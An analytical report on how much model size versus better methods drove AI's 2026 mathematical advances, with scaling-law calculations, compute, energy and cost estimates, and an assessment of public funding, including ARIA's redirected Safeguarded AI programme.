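Hardware was another reason model sizes jumped in 2026. A model runs efficiently only if its parameters fit in the memory of one tightly linked group of chips. For years the standard Nvidia server had about 1 terabyte, which a trillion parameters would fill at one byte each. The systems that replaced it have 14 to 20 terabytes, so developers could offer customers models several times larger.

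Comparisons within Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that size accounted for a modest share of the gain. Fable 5.2 has a larger base model than Opus 5.5, which went through post-training in the same batch, and scores 2.0 points higher on the AECI. Fable 5.2, released in the autumn, scores 9.5 points higher than Fable 5 did in June. Opus 5.5 also beat Fable 5.1, released only a month earlier, by 2.8 points and had a lower pretraining loss. If each class stayed roughly the same size throughout, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, a few months of better methods raised scores more than the step from Opus to Fable did. However, a two-point difference on an average of many benchmarks could hide a larger advantage on the hardest problems.

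METR investigated research at Anthropic and, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could instead see a single jump at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Model size would explain such a jump, but it can't be the full explanation, because the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models keep rising faster than the old trend.

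dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a combination fits well, with a substantial jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The jump is where size has its strongest claim. The faster pace afterwards needs another explanation, since a single increase in size would bring only a one-off jump.

METR's explanation for the faster pace is automated research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up only once. Perhaps Anthropic instead benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's analysis supports the 2024 part of this account, since it found a 90 percent acceleration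 across the industry in April of that year. The cause of Anthropic's later acceleration is harder to check, because Anthropic was also using AI more and more in its research at the time. Under either explanation, the faster pace is not evidence that larger models produced the advances.

### Which explanation fits the mathematics

Most of these measurements concern general capability or code prediction, which are not the same as proving theorems. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks and on Epoch's overall index in September 2026, but not on software engineering. If lower loss on OpenAI's code made a model better at everything, we would expect Astra to lead on software engineering in particular. The results suggest that OpenAI's choices about data and reinforcement learning favoured mathematics, although Epoch compared different companies'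 models rather than two versions of one model.

Pachocki's experience suggests the opposite, since OpenAI's groundbreaking results on open problems began with the upgrade to the model at about 0.76. This is closer to a controlled comparison than the public record, because the people and the kind of problem stayed the same. It's good evidence that something about the new model mattered, but that model presumably had newer reinforcement learning as well as a better base, and may have had a larger inference budget. OpenAI could separate these effects by applying the current reinforcement learning to an old base, such as GPT-5.2's, and testing the result on the same problems with the new model's inference budget.

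First Proof is the most ambiguous result. It took place in the month when METR's fitted trend bends, so a model used for it could have had either an old base or a new one. Aletheia repeatedly checked and revised its work, which favours thinking time as the explanation. The Jacobian result better supports the case for size, because Fable 5 belongs to a class that was probably several times larger than earlier Claude models. But Fable 5 also benefited from more than a year of improvements in training methods since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody has shown that a smaller model with the same training would have failed.

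Both sides can cite the Fourier results, which are evidence for better pretraining. The results support Pachocki's argument about loss, because they came when loss had fallen far below its old level. They offer little support for the narrower claim about parameters, because most of the fall seems to have come from better methods and OpenAI's largest run was on hold. We can't tell from a single proof, even of the Riemann hypothesis, what made it possible. It would help much more to know how many attempts the model needed, what they cost, and how a smaller model did with the same budget. Success rates on a fixed list of open problems would be better still, since companies have much more reason to publicise the problems their models solve than the ones they don't.

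This record is hardest to explain for people who think no model is large enough without built-in symbolic machinery. In 2024, Google DeepMind won olympiad silver with a system designed around the proof assistant Lean. A year later, two companies won gold without Lean, using neural networks that worked in ordinary language. The record better supports the milder claim that people should not trust a network's answer until an exact method has checked it. After AI found the proof of OpenAI's November result on the Fourier transform, Lean verified it step by step, so mathematicians could rely on it without first reading every line.

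Reinforcement learning and inference compute best explain the progress up to the end of 2025. Pretraining explains more of the progress in 2026, when it began to improve again and the most impressive mathematics followed. Larger models probably contributed, most clearly in the case of Mythos, but the compute figures and the comparison of Opus with Fable suggest that better methods contributed more. Microsoft's MAI-2 could be used to test, outside OpenAI, whether the quality of the base model matters most. Its base model's loss of 0.819 is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If base quality does matter most, MAI-2 should be about as good at research mathematics as GPT-5.6 Sol after comparable reinforcement learning, whatever the two models' sizes.

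## How large a model would have to be

Better methods probably contributed more than size to AI's mathematical results in 2026, but a developer who wants to test whether a larger model would reason better still has to choose a number of parameters. Researchers have tried to estimate that number by using the scaling law to calculate the size needed for a given performance, by fine-tuning small models on the ability they want to predict in larger ones, and by measuring how much information a network of a given size can reason over. Each method's estimate applies only to one kind of model trained on one kind of data.

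### Running the scaling law backwards

A developer can use the scaling law to work out how many parameters and tokens it would take to reach a target loss. Under the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 consists of a floor of 1.69, a parameter penalty of 0.084 and a data penalty of 0.163. Suppose the developer starts from Chinchilla and wants to halve both penalties.

The parameter penalty is A/N^α, so halving it requires multiplying the parameter count N by 2^(1/α), which is 7.7 when α is 0.34. Halving the data penalty requires multiplying the number of tokens by 2^(1/β), which is 11.9 when β is 0.28. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving both penalties takes about 91 times as much compute. The table shows the effect of repeated halvings.

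| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 |
| Penalties halved once | 540 billion | 17 trillion | 5.4 × 10^25 | 1.81 |
| Penalties halved twice | 4.1 trillion | 198 trillion | 4.9 × 10^27 | 1.75 |

A bigger network alone would not be enough, because with only 1.4 trillion training tokens, the data penalty keeps the loss above 1.85 however many parameters the model has. The model could not reach even the loss in the second row.

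With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, each halving of the loss above the floor takes about 49 times the compute, less than with the original constants. Two halvings then take 3.8 trillion parameters, 62 trillion tokens and 1.4 × 10^27 operations. The original constants give nearly the same network size but require about three times as much text and more than three times as much compute. The refitted exponents each have a standard error of 0.02, and moving both by one standard error in the same direction changes the factor of 49 to 40 or 61. The floor has a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's remaining loss above it.

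More careful fitting does not remove the uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote an algorithm that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. On four real data sets, the standard procedure's fits had errors between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. But on an artificial data set, two fits with errors within 1 percent of the minimum gave estimates of the compute needed for the same loss that differed by a factor of 75 when extended to 300 times the training range. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about the formula, the training set-up and the fitting can change a study's conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work.

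### Why OpenAI's losses do not convert into sizes

The Chinchilla constants can't be used to calculate the model size for Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70, because they put the lowest possible loss at 1.69. Every loss that OpenAI has published is below 1. The two sets of losses come from different text, and OpenAI's own code may be much more predictable. OpenAI would have to fit its own constants, including the lowest possible loss, which it says it does not know.

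The compute needed depends heavily on the unknown floor. Suppose the refitted Chinchilla exponents applied to OpenAI's code, which is a guess, and the company wanted to lower its loss from 0.76 to 0.69 without better methods. It would have to multiply its compute by (gap before ÷ gap after)^5.6, where the gap is the loss minus the floor and 5.6 is 1/α + 1/β.

| Assumed floor | Gap before | Gap after | Increase in compute | Increase in parameters |
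|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 6 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 25 times | 5 times |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 290 times | 18 times |

The floor is below 0.732, because OpenAI has an unreleased model with that loss, but this does not rule out any row of the table. OpenAI also keeps its models' sizes secret, so outsiders could not convert the last column into a parameter count even if they knew the floor.

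### Fine-tuning small models to foresee an ability

Even a perfect scaling law would predict only the size needed to reach a given loss, not the size needed for a given ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast abilities directly, using only models that lacked them. They fine-tuned these models, which means they trained them further on examples of one task. A model that does no better than chance with a few examples in its prompt may beat chance after fine-tuning on several thousand. When the researchers used more examples, weaker models could learn the task.

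They described the scores with a line that stays flat until the pretraining loss L falls to a threshold T, then rises:

score = g + s × max(T − L, 0)

Here g is the score from guessing and s is the slope. The threshold depends on n, the number of fine-tuning examples, according to T(n) = k(log n)^a + c. The researchers fitted k, a and c to fine-tuned small models, then set n to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. For example, if a = 1 and models start to improve at a loss of 2.2 with 6,400 examples, 2.1 with 1,600 and 2.0 with 400, the threshold falls by 0.1 each time n falls to a quarter. With about six examples it would be 1.7, so a model that has not been fine-tuned should begin to show the ability at that loss.

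Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to saved checkpoints of the smallest model and used the other two to check the forecasts. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the better checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed.

| Test | Subject | Compute at the threshold, relative to the best model used in the forecast |
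|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

A forecast that reaches four times the compute falls far short of the hundredfold steps between early GPT releases. If developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, four times the compute means only twice the parameters. The figure for GSM8K, the test closest to symbolic reasoning, is also slightly uncertain, because a forecast from somewhat better checkpoints narrowly failed. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which reached 1,000 times the compute but covered only abilities that smaller models already had.

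They also made one forecast that they could not check. Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16 percent of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. They estimated the threshold at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest model, which they converted to roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, the 0.1 tolerance is generous. If 0.15 corresponds to 4.6 times the parameters, 0.1 corresponds to nearly three times, so a forecast could count as successful and still be wrong about size by a factor of nearly three.

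The forecast of 325 billion parameters applies only to larger models trained in the same way as Llama 2, whose training data reportedly included little chosen for programming. DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, later solved 36 percent of LiveCodeBench, another set of competition programming problems. The forecast could still be right for models trained like Llama 2, but a funder who assumed that programming ability always requires a model that large would have overpaid.

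The method's main advantage is that it needs no new pretraining, which makes it inexpensive. It should be most useful for abilities that are just beyond current models and have plenty of examples, such as slightly harder formal proofs. Research mathematics combines many skills, and Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on such tasks.

### How many parameters a body of knowledge needs

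Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, asked how small a model can be and still reason as well as any larger model trained on the same facts. They trained models on knowledge graphs, which are collections of entities joined by relations. The models had to infer new relations by combining known ones, as in Minegishi and colleagues' composition task. They had to choose the right entity from ten options without writing any steps, which the researchers call implicit reasoning. The researchers replaced all names with random numbers so that the models could not use word meanings.

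After enough training, the best achievable score depended only on the graph, and the size of the smallest model that reached it was stable. Larger models could match that score but not beat it. They did worse only when they were trained for so long that they overfitted, learning the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. The "optimal" size in these experiments is therefore the smallest that can reach the best score, and adding parameters beyond it does not necessarily harm reasoning.

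The researchers found that this size rises roughly in line with a quantity they call graph search entropy:

H = N × (log₂ λ + R)

N is the number of entities, and λ measures how quickly possible routes multiply as someone follows links through the graph (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the table recording which entities are linked). R is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which type of relation comes next. In a graph with 10,000 entities, a λ of 8 and an R of 2, each entity contributes 3 + 2 = 5 bits, for a total of 50,000 bits.

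The fitted line rises by about 124 parameters per bit, so this graph would need roughly 6.2 million parameters. At that rate, each parameter supports reasoning over about 0.008 bits. Other researchers have estimated that a model can memorise about 2 bits per parameter, 250 times as many, though Wang and colleagues point out that the two studies measure information differently. The line explained 85 percent of the variation in the best model size across artificial graphs. It also came close to predicting the best size for FB15K-237, a real graph with 14,505 entities and 310,116 facts.

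Adding entities, facts or types of relation raised the required model size, but adding logical rules hardly changed it. In this setting, the required size therefore depended mainly on how much material there was to search. If the same were true of mathematics, a larger model would help most with problems that draw on many scattered theorems, and least with long calculations that apply a few rules.

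The results are hard to apply to a frontier model. At 1,024 facts per training step, 10,000 steps would take a model through FB15K-237 about 33 times, and few developers repeat most of their text that often. Wang and colleagues also expect real language to need fewer parameters per bit, because words with related meanings let a model compress what it learns. They suggest extracting a knowledge graph from a pretraining corpus, calculating its entropy and using the fitted line to find the necessary size. By their ratio, a trillion parameters would be enough for about 8 billion bits, but nobody knows how many bits research mathematics contains. The estimate would also apply only to short inferences from stored facts, since long derivations also depend on layers and written steps.

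### Why the threshold moves

All these estimates go out of date as methods improve. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on the same hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, worth $2,500. A 33-fold speedup equals about 350 compounded gains of 1%, so at that rate the full speedup would have cost less than a million dollars, although METR considers its estimate very uncertain.

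Some of these gains come from using the chips more efficiently, and techniques that work for a very small model may fail for a very large one. But suppose developers could match the loss of the 540-billion-parameter model in the first table with a 33-fold saving in operations. If they kept the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the model's size would fall by a factor of √33, to about 94 billion parameters.

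Researchers disagree about how fast methods for large models are improving. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that one study of algorithmic progress tested only six techniques. The study left out most of the advances in DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, such as dividing the network into hundreds of small experts and using only eight for each token. Estimates of effective compute are therefore uncertain too, because they depend on how much compute each improvement saves. METR (2026) adds that an acceleration shows up in capability scores only after the improved models exist, and that separating its causes requires estimates of both human research and training compute.

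A target set in terms of loss avoids part of the difficulty, because it still applies when a model can reach that loss with fewer operations. thezvi quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute as a basis for limits on AI development, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency. For comparisons between companies, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests measuring bits per byte of text instead of loss per token. A loss of 0.76 nats per token is 1.10 bits, so if the average token is four bytes long, the model needs to reach about 0.27 bits per byte. Measuring per byte removes the effect of how each company splits text into tokens, but the companies still have to use the same test text.

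The loss at which an ability appears can also change. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training data, measuring the loss of both on the same web text. The second version began to beat chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, so better data made the ability appear earlier even when progress is measured by loss. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking can have the same effect.

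Trends in loss can also be used to forecast when a model will cross a threshold, without estimating its size. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026. The unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, a model would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and almost two and a half years to reach 0.68. The faster rate may not last, and a developer could achieve either rate with a larger network, better methods or both.

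### Models in use and in training

Developers have built larger models without a reliable estimate of how large they need to be. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, the largest Chinese models grew from 671 billion total parameters in DeepSeek-V3 to a trillion in Kimi K2, and then to 2.8 trillion in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and 2.4 trillion in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, both from 2026. Qwen3.8-Max uses about 95 billion of its parameters per token.

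On September 22, Alibaba confirmed that it was training Qwen 4 and said its plans for Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 included models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. ByteDance is aiming for a similar scale, according to a *Financial Times* report that the company has not confirmed. Neither plan provides evidence yet about what models of that size can do.

Total parameter counts also exaggerate how far such models are along the scaling curve. Qwen3.8-Max uses about 4 percent of its parameters for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an invented but realistic figure, the 6ND rule gives 1.7 × 10^25 training operations, slightly fewer than GPT-4 probably took in 2023. A 10-trillion-parameter model with the same share of active parameters would use about 400 billion per token, fewer than the dense model in the second row of the first table. The extra stored parameters probably help,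 but Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to dense models, so we can't use it to estimate how much.

### Chips, power and data

A developer who wants many more active parameters soon runs into physical limits. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in October 2025 that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 processors, and probably more. A run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10^27 operations, would need about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about three months. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 processors at the start of 2025, and the company expected to have more than a million online by the end of the year. Newer chips are more powerful, so the same run would now need fewer.

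The chips also have to work together. In 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis was thought to be the only data centre big enough to host a 10^27 run by itself. Other companies would have had to connect several sites, which is less efficient. Some observers suggested that xAI had already completed such a run, but other estimates put its largest run at about 10^26.

The supply of computing capacity also limits how quickly models can grow. To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would have to increase its capacity tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years might be feasible, because it would require about fivefold growth a year. At that rate, and without better methods, a developer would need about 2.8 years to achieve the 91-fold increase that halves both penalties.

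Electricity is a similarly large constraint. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling. The 200,000 chips would draw about 280 megawatts, and the 800,000 about 1.1 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Data may be the tighter limit at the scale in the first table's last row. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Halving Chinchilla's penalties twice would take four times that many tokens under the refitted constants and almost 13 times that many under the original ones. Developers can repeat text or generate more, and Transformer lists the need for better synthetic data among the bottlenecks developers are trying to remove.

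### What it costs to train and serve

The cost of training DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough price for computation. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimated that pretraining cost about $5 million. At the same price per operation, larger runs would cost the following.

| Training run | Compute | Cost at DeepSeek-V3's rate |
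|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's penalties halved once | 5.4 × 10^25 | $80 million |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | $150 million |
| The next step that Epoch expected by 2027 | 10^27 | $1.5 billion |
| Chinchilla's penalties halved twice | 4.9 × 10^27 | $7.5 billion |

These figures cover only the computing for one successful pretraining run. Many developers would pay more because DeepSeek was unusually efficient, although newer chips lower the price. The largest companies can afford such runs. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on data centres in 2025, and Alphabet raised its planned capital spending to $85 billion. These companies are shorter of spare chips than of money, partly because they also need chips to run models for users. Transformer cites an estimate that this took 44 percent of OpenAI's computing power.

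Serving costs also grow with active parameters. Processing a token takes about a third as much arithmetic in serving as in training, so serving overtakes training in total arithmetic once the model has handled three times as many tokens as it trained on. For the 540-billion-parameter model, that is about 50 trillion tokens. A service with a billion users who each used 1,000 tokens a day would reach that total in 50 days.

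Memory also limits model size. A model with ten trillion parameters would fit in the newest groups of linked chips but leave limited room for users' conversations. Nesov, a forum commentator on AI hardware, expects companies to finish installing most of Nvidia's much larger Rubin Ultra systems only in 2029. He thinks companies such as OpenAI that lack access to large numbers of Google's chips will need those systems before they can offer the next size of flagship model to all their users.

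Serving a model may therefore limit its size before training does. At 20 training tokens per active parameter, 10^27 operations are enough to train a model with about 2.9 trillion active parameters. That model would do 30 times as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3.8-Max, so it would be very expensive to run as a chatbot. A model meant only for open problems in mathematics would answer far fewer questions, so its developer could accept a much higher cost per answer.

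## Whether public funders should pay for larger models

A training run of 10^27 operations would cost about $1.5 billion in computing at DeepSeek-V3's rate, which a large government could afford. The argument against paying for one has four premises: companies will build larger models anyway, public budgets are too small to matter, nobody knows how large the model must be, and the same money would do more elsewhere. Each premise has some evidence, but some are stronger than others, and they have little bearing on funders who want something other than a jump in reasoning.

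### Whether companies will scale anyway

A grant's additionality, or what it adds that would not have happened anyway, depends here on the chance p that a company will build a comparable model regardless. Let V be the model's full value to the public, and A the part of that value that exists only if the model is publicly owned, for example because outsiders can inspect it. The grant then adds

(1 − p) × V + p × A

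Suppose, for illustration, that a model is worth $10 billion to the public, a grant to build it costs $1.5 billion, and a company is 90 percent likely to build a similar one without the grant. If public ownership has no value of its own, the grant adds only $1 billion, less than it costs. If public ownership is worth an extra $2 billion when a company would have built a model anyway, the grant adds $2.8 billion. The grant breaks even when that extra value is about $560 million. A high chance that a company will build a similar model therefore doesn't settle whether public funders should pay for one.

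Private spending suggests that p is high. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Without Oracle, the total for 2026 may reach $740 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

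It is less clear how long this spending can last. The five companies spent $31.8 billion more in the quarter than their operations brought in. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's projection that the four largest cloud companies will invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate in cash. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of these companies to announce a cut within six months.

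A cut would not necessarily stop scaling, though. Halving the $740 billion would still leave $370 billion a year, and when PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies, none planned to reduce their AI budget.

A better objection is that companies build the models they can sell. A company might never train a model that is too expensive to serve to a billion users, even if it might be worth having for open problems in mathematics. OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4.5, which shows that commercial pressure can reduce model size. But the gap between what companies train and what would be useful for research may be narrow. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models, and OpenAI used one on the First Proof questions, so companies evidently will train some models for research before they have customers for them.

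### How public budgets compare

The five companies' spending averages about $2.5 billion a day. The table shows how long they would take to spend as much as the budgets of some public programmes. Euros are converted at the rate in Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), where €10 billion is $11.4 billion, and pounds at an assumed rate of $1.33.

| Public programme | Budget | Equivalent in the five companies' spending |
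|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, all planned public money | €10 billion | 4.6 days |
| EU gigafactories, firm EU money | About €1 billion | 11 hours |
| UK Safeguarded AI programme | £59 million | 45 minutes |
| The machine-learning grant that programme cancelled | £18 million | 14 minutes |

The real gap between public budgets and the companies' spending exaggerates how far a public funder is from being able to train a model, because the companies' figures include warehouses and offices, and much of their computing serves customers. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, €10 billion would buy the computing for about seven training runs of 10^27 operations each. The whole £59 million UK programme would buy about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the upper limit for most Claude models of 2026.

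So a British research agency could not afford to train one model, but the European Union could. The claim that public budgets are too small is much more convincing if the aim is to keep up with companies. As Kaplan points out, developers also need compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so the final run is only part of the bill. A company can also follow a disappointing run with another within months, but a public funder that has spent years assembling the money for one run probably cannot.

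### Whether a public run would miss the threshold

Suppose a funder thinks the next jump requires between 10^26 and 10^29 operations, with every tenfold interval equally likely. A run of 10^27 operations costs about $1.5 billion and has a one in three chance of being large enough. Raising the chance to two in three takes 10^28 operations and about $15 billion. A large enough run may still fail, since Zhao and colleagues found that networks large enough to learn a skill sometimes didn't learn it, depending on the random seed. If a large enough run succeeds 70 percent of the time, the $1.5 billion run has a 23 percent chance of producing the jump.

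Companies face the same odds, but a company can still sell a model that misses the threshold. A public funder that paid for a jump in reasoning would have only a costly research model. That is a good reason for a public funder not to bet on a jump, but it doesn't count against a funder who would be content with the research model.

Uncertainty about the threshold also makes cheap experiments more valuable. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' experiment with 200 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, at 20 training tokens per parameter, would cost about $1.8 million at DeepSeek-V3's rate, or $9,000 a run. A real project would cost more, since few laboratories are as efficient as DeepSeek and this estimate leaves out staff. Still, for less than a tenth of the UK's cancelled grant, a funder could find out how the odds of learning a symbolic skill change at a size that matters in practice. Companies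 have little reason to publish such a study even if they have done one. However, the results may not predict what much larger models can do, because the best forecasts of emergent abilities have extended to only about four times the compute of the models they were based on.

### The UK agency that expected the abilities to arrive by default

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious, high-risk research, has acted openly on the argument from additionality. One of its tests for a programme is that the goal must be unlikely to be achieved without the programme.

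The plan for its Safeguarded AI programme came from David Dalrymple, a mathematician and software engineer known as davidad. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" for AI systems that control things like electricity grids. People and AI would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as harm. An AI system would then search for a proof that the controller keeps the probability of harm below an agreed limit, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof. The controller could act only within limits that had passed the check.

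The programme had three parts: the mathematical language and software, the machine learning, and the applications. The machine-learning part had four tasks:

- turning experts' descriptions of a system into formal models;
- reasoning consistently about those models;
- producing safety guarantees that a program could check;
- training controllers that could earn such guarantees.

Dalrymple planned to fine-tune copies of existing models in several ways, and never intended to pretrain a rival to the leading ones.

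In June 2025, ARIA invited bids for this work, offering a single grant of £18 million to a British non-profit from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027 (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025). Companies and universities could not hold the grant directly, but they could set up an affiliated non-profit. Applicants needed at least £3.6 million from other sources, strong security and a board bound to act in the interests of humanity. They also had to predict how their measures of success would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI, so ARIA was already asking how much of the progress would be due to its funding. It had also paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, according to the *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

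On 28 November 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements were consistent with this. He had concluded that ARIA would more likely than not choose no team. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable than before, he said, "because we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed that they should.

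Nora Ammann, who took over as programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for mathematical assurance, meaning software for proving that programs and machines behave as they should. The tools will be open source or under permissive licences, and their main users will be AI agents. The tools centre on a shared store of models, specifications and proofs. An agent can submit a theorem with a proof, and the store can refuse the theorem if the proof fails. Many agents can work on separate copies at once and merge the results later. Other teams are working on the underlying theory and on ways for people to inspect specifications, since a valid proof is of little use if the specification is wrong.

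ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* main page. Teams work in eight-week sprints and can use any AI they can get, according to SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. In effect, ARIA has decided that its researchers will get capable models from companies.

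ARIA's decision shows that a specialised layer on top of existing models can quickly lose its additionality. ARIA announced that it had abandoned the plan only five months after calling for proposals. The decision is not evidence against public funding for larger models, because ARIA never considered paying for one. Even if the whole £18 million had gone on computing, it would have bought about 1.6 × 10^25 operations at DeepSeek-V3's rate, slightly less than GPT-4 probably took in 2023.

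The decision also relied on a forecast, and because the project was cancelled, nobody knows what it would have achieved. The forecast looks right in formal mathematics, where several systems had reported solving every problem in PutnamBench by September 2026. Those results are much weaker evidence about proving that a neural network will control a power grid safely, which was closer to the purpose of the £18 million. Ammann herself says it is an open question how fast formal methods will spread beyond cybersecurity.

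### What funders support instead

Public funders who don't fund larger models can instead pay for formal libraries, proof assistants, benchmarks and theory. This money is likely to support work that would not otherwise be done, because everyone can use the results and no company benefits enough to pay for all of it. In 2023, Kontorovich identified the shortage of formal proofs as the main obstacle. The proof assistant Lean later checked proofs for many of the systems that overcame it, including those built by companies.

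ARIA's earlier call for software developers offered £14.2 million for three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) began a programme called AIMing in 2024 for joint work on AI, formal methods and mathematical reasoning. In August 2025 the NSF announced more than $74 million for six mathematical institutes, including Avigad's new institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon. The philanthropic AI for Math Fund gave $18 million to 29 projects in September 2025. Its backers are Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets, and its grants cover tools, data sets and work to make proof assistants easier to use.

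The US defence research agency DARPA started a more ambitious programme, expMath, in 2025. It aims to build an AI co-author for mathematicians that can break a large problem into smaller lemmas and translate between ordinary mathematical writing and formal proofs.

However, the additionality test also applies to these grants. Companies' models now prove open conjectures and write formal proofs, so much of what DARPA wanted from an AI co-author may have arrived without public funding, as ARIA expected of its own project. Paying people to translate textbooks into Lean by hand also makes less sense once a model can do most of the translation. The hardest work to replace is probably what companies neglect, such as checking that formal definitions mean what mathematicians intend, maintaining shared libraries for decades and keeping test problems secret. Ammann's programme ends in 2027, and she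 says that maintaining its open-source tools after that is an unsolved problem.

Benchmarks also need to be replaced regularly, now that AI systems have solved all of PutnamBench. A public body could keep a sealed list of research problems, give every developer's models the same budget, and publish the failures along with the successes. This would cost very little compared with a training run and provide the success rates that companies leave out of their announcements.

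Dalrymple argues that tools and scaling also support each other. AI companies want hard new tasks for training, and a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of software tests. A better proof assistant may therefore improve the next large model, while the funder pays only for the tool. For someone whose only goal is better symbolic reasoning, this is the best argument for funding tools instead of larger models. But the companies would get the improvement first, which is a drawback for anyone worried about private power.

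### What a public model could offer that a private one does not

The case for public models rests mainly on the value of public ownership itself (A in the formula above). Supporters usually have in mind access for researchers, open science, national independence and limits on private power.

Open science is the reason for public funding with the best evidence. Huang and colleagues could test how size affects the learning of rare tasks because the non-profit Ai2 had published its OLMo design. Baherwani and colleagues could look for sudden changes during training because Pythia came with its saved checkpoints. OpenAI is secretive about its models, so even GPT-6.2 Astra's best results reveal little about what size adds. But OLMo and Pythia were useful at a few billion parameters or less because they were open and well documented, which supports funding public models in general more than very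 large ones.

Researchers' need for access to large models is now a weaker argument for public funding, because they can already download Chinese models with trillions of parameters. However, the developers of those models usually release the trained parameters without the training data, so outsiders can examine a model but can't separate the effects of its size, data and distillation. A publicly funded model would add the most if its developers published everything, including failed training runs.

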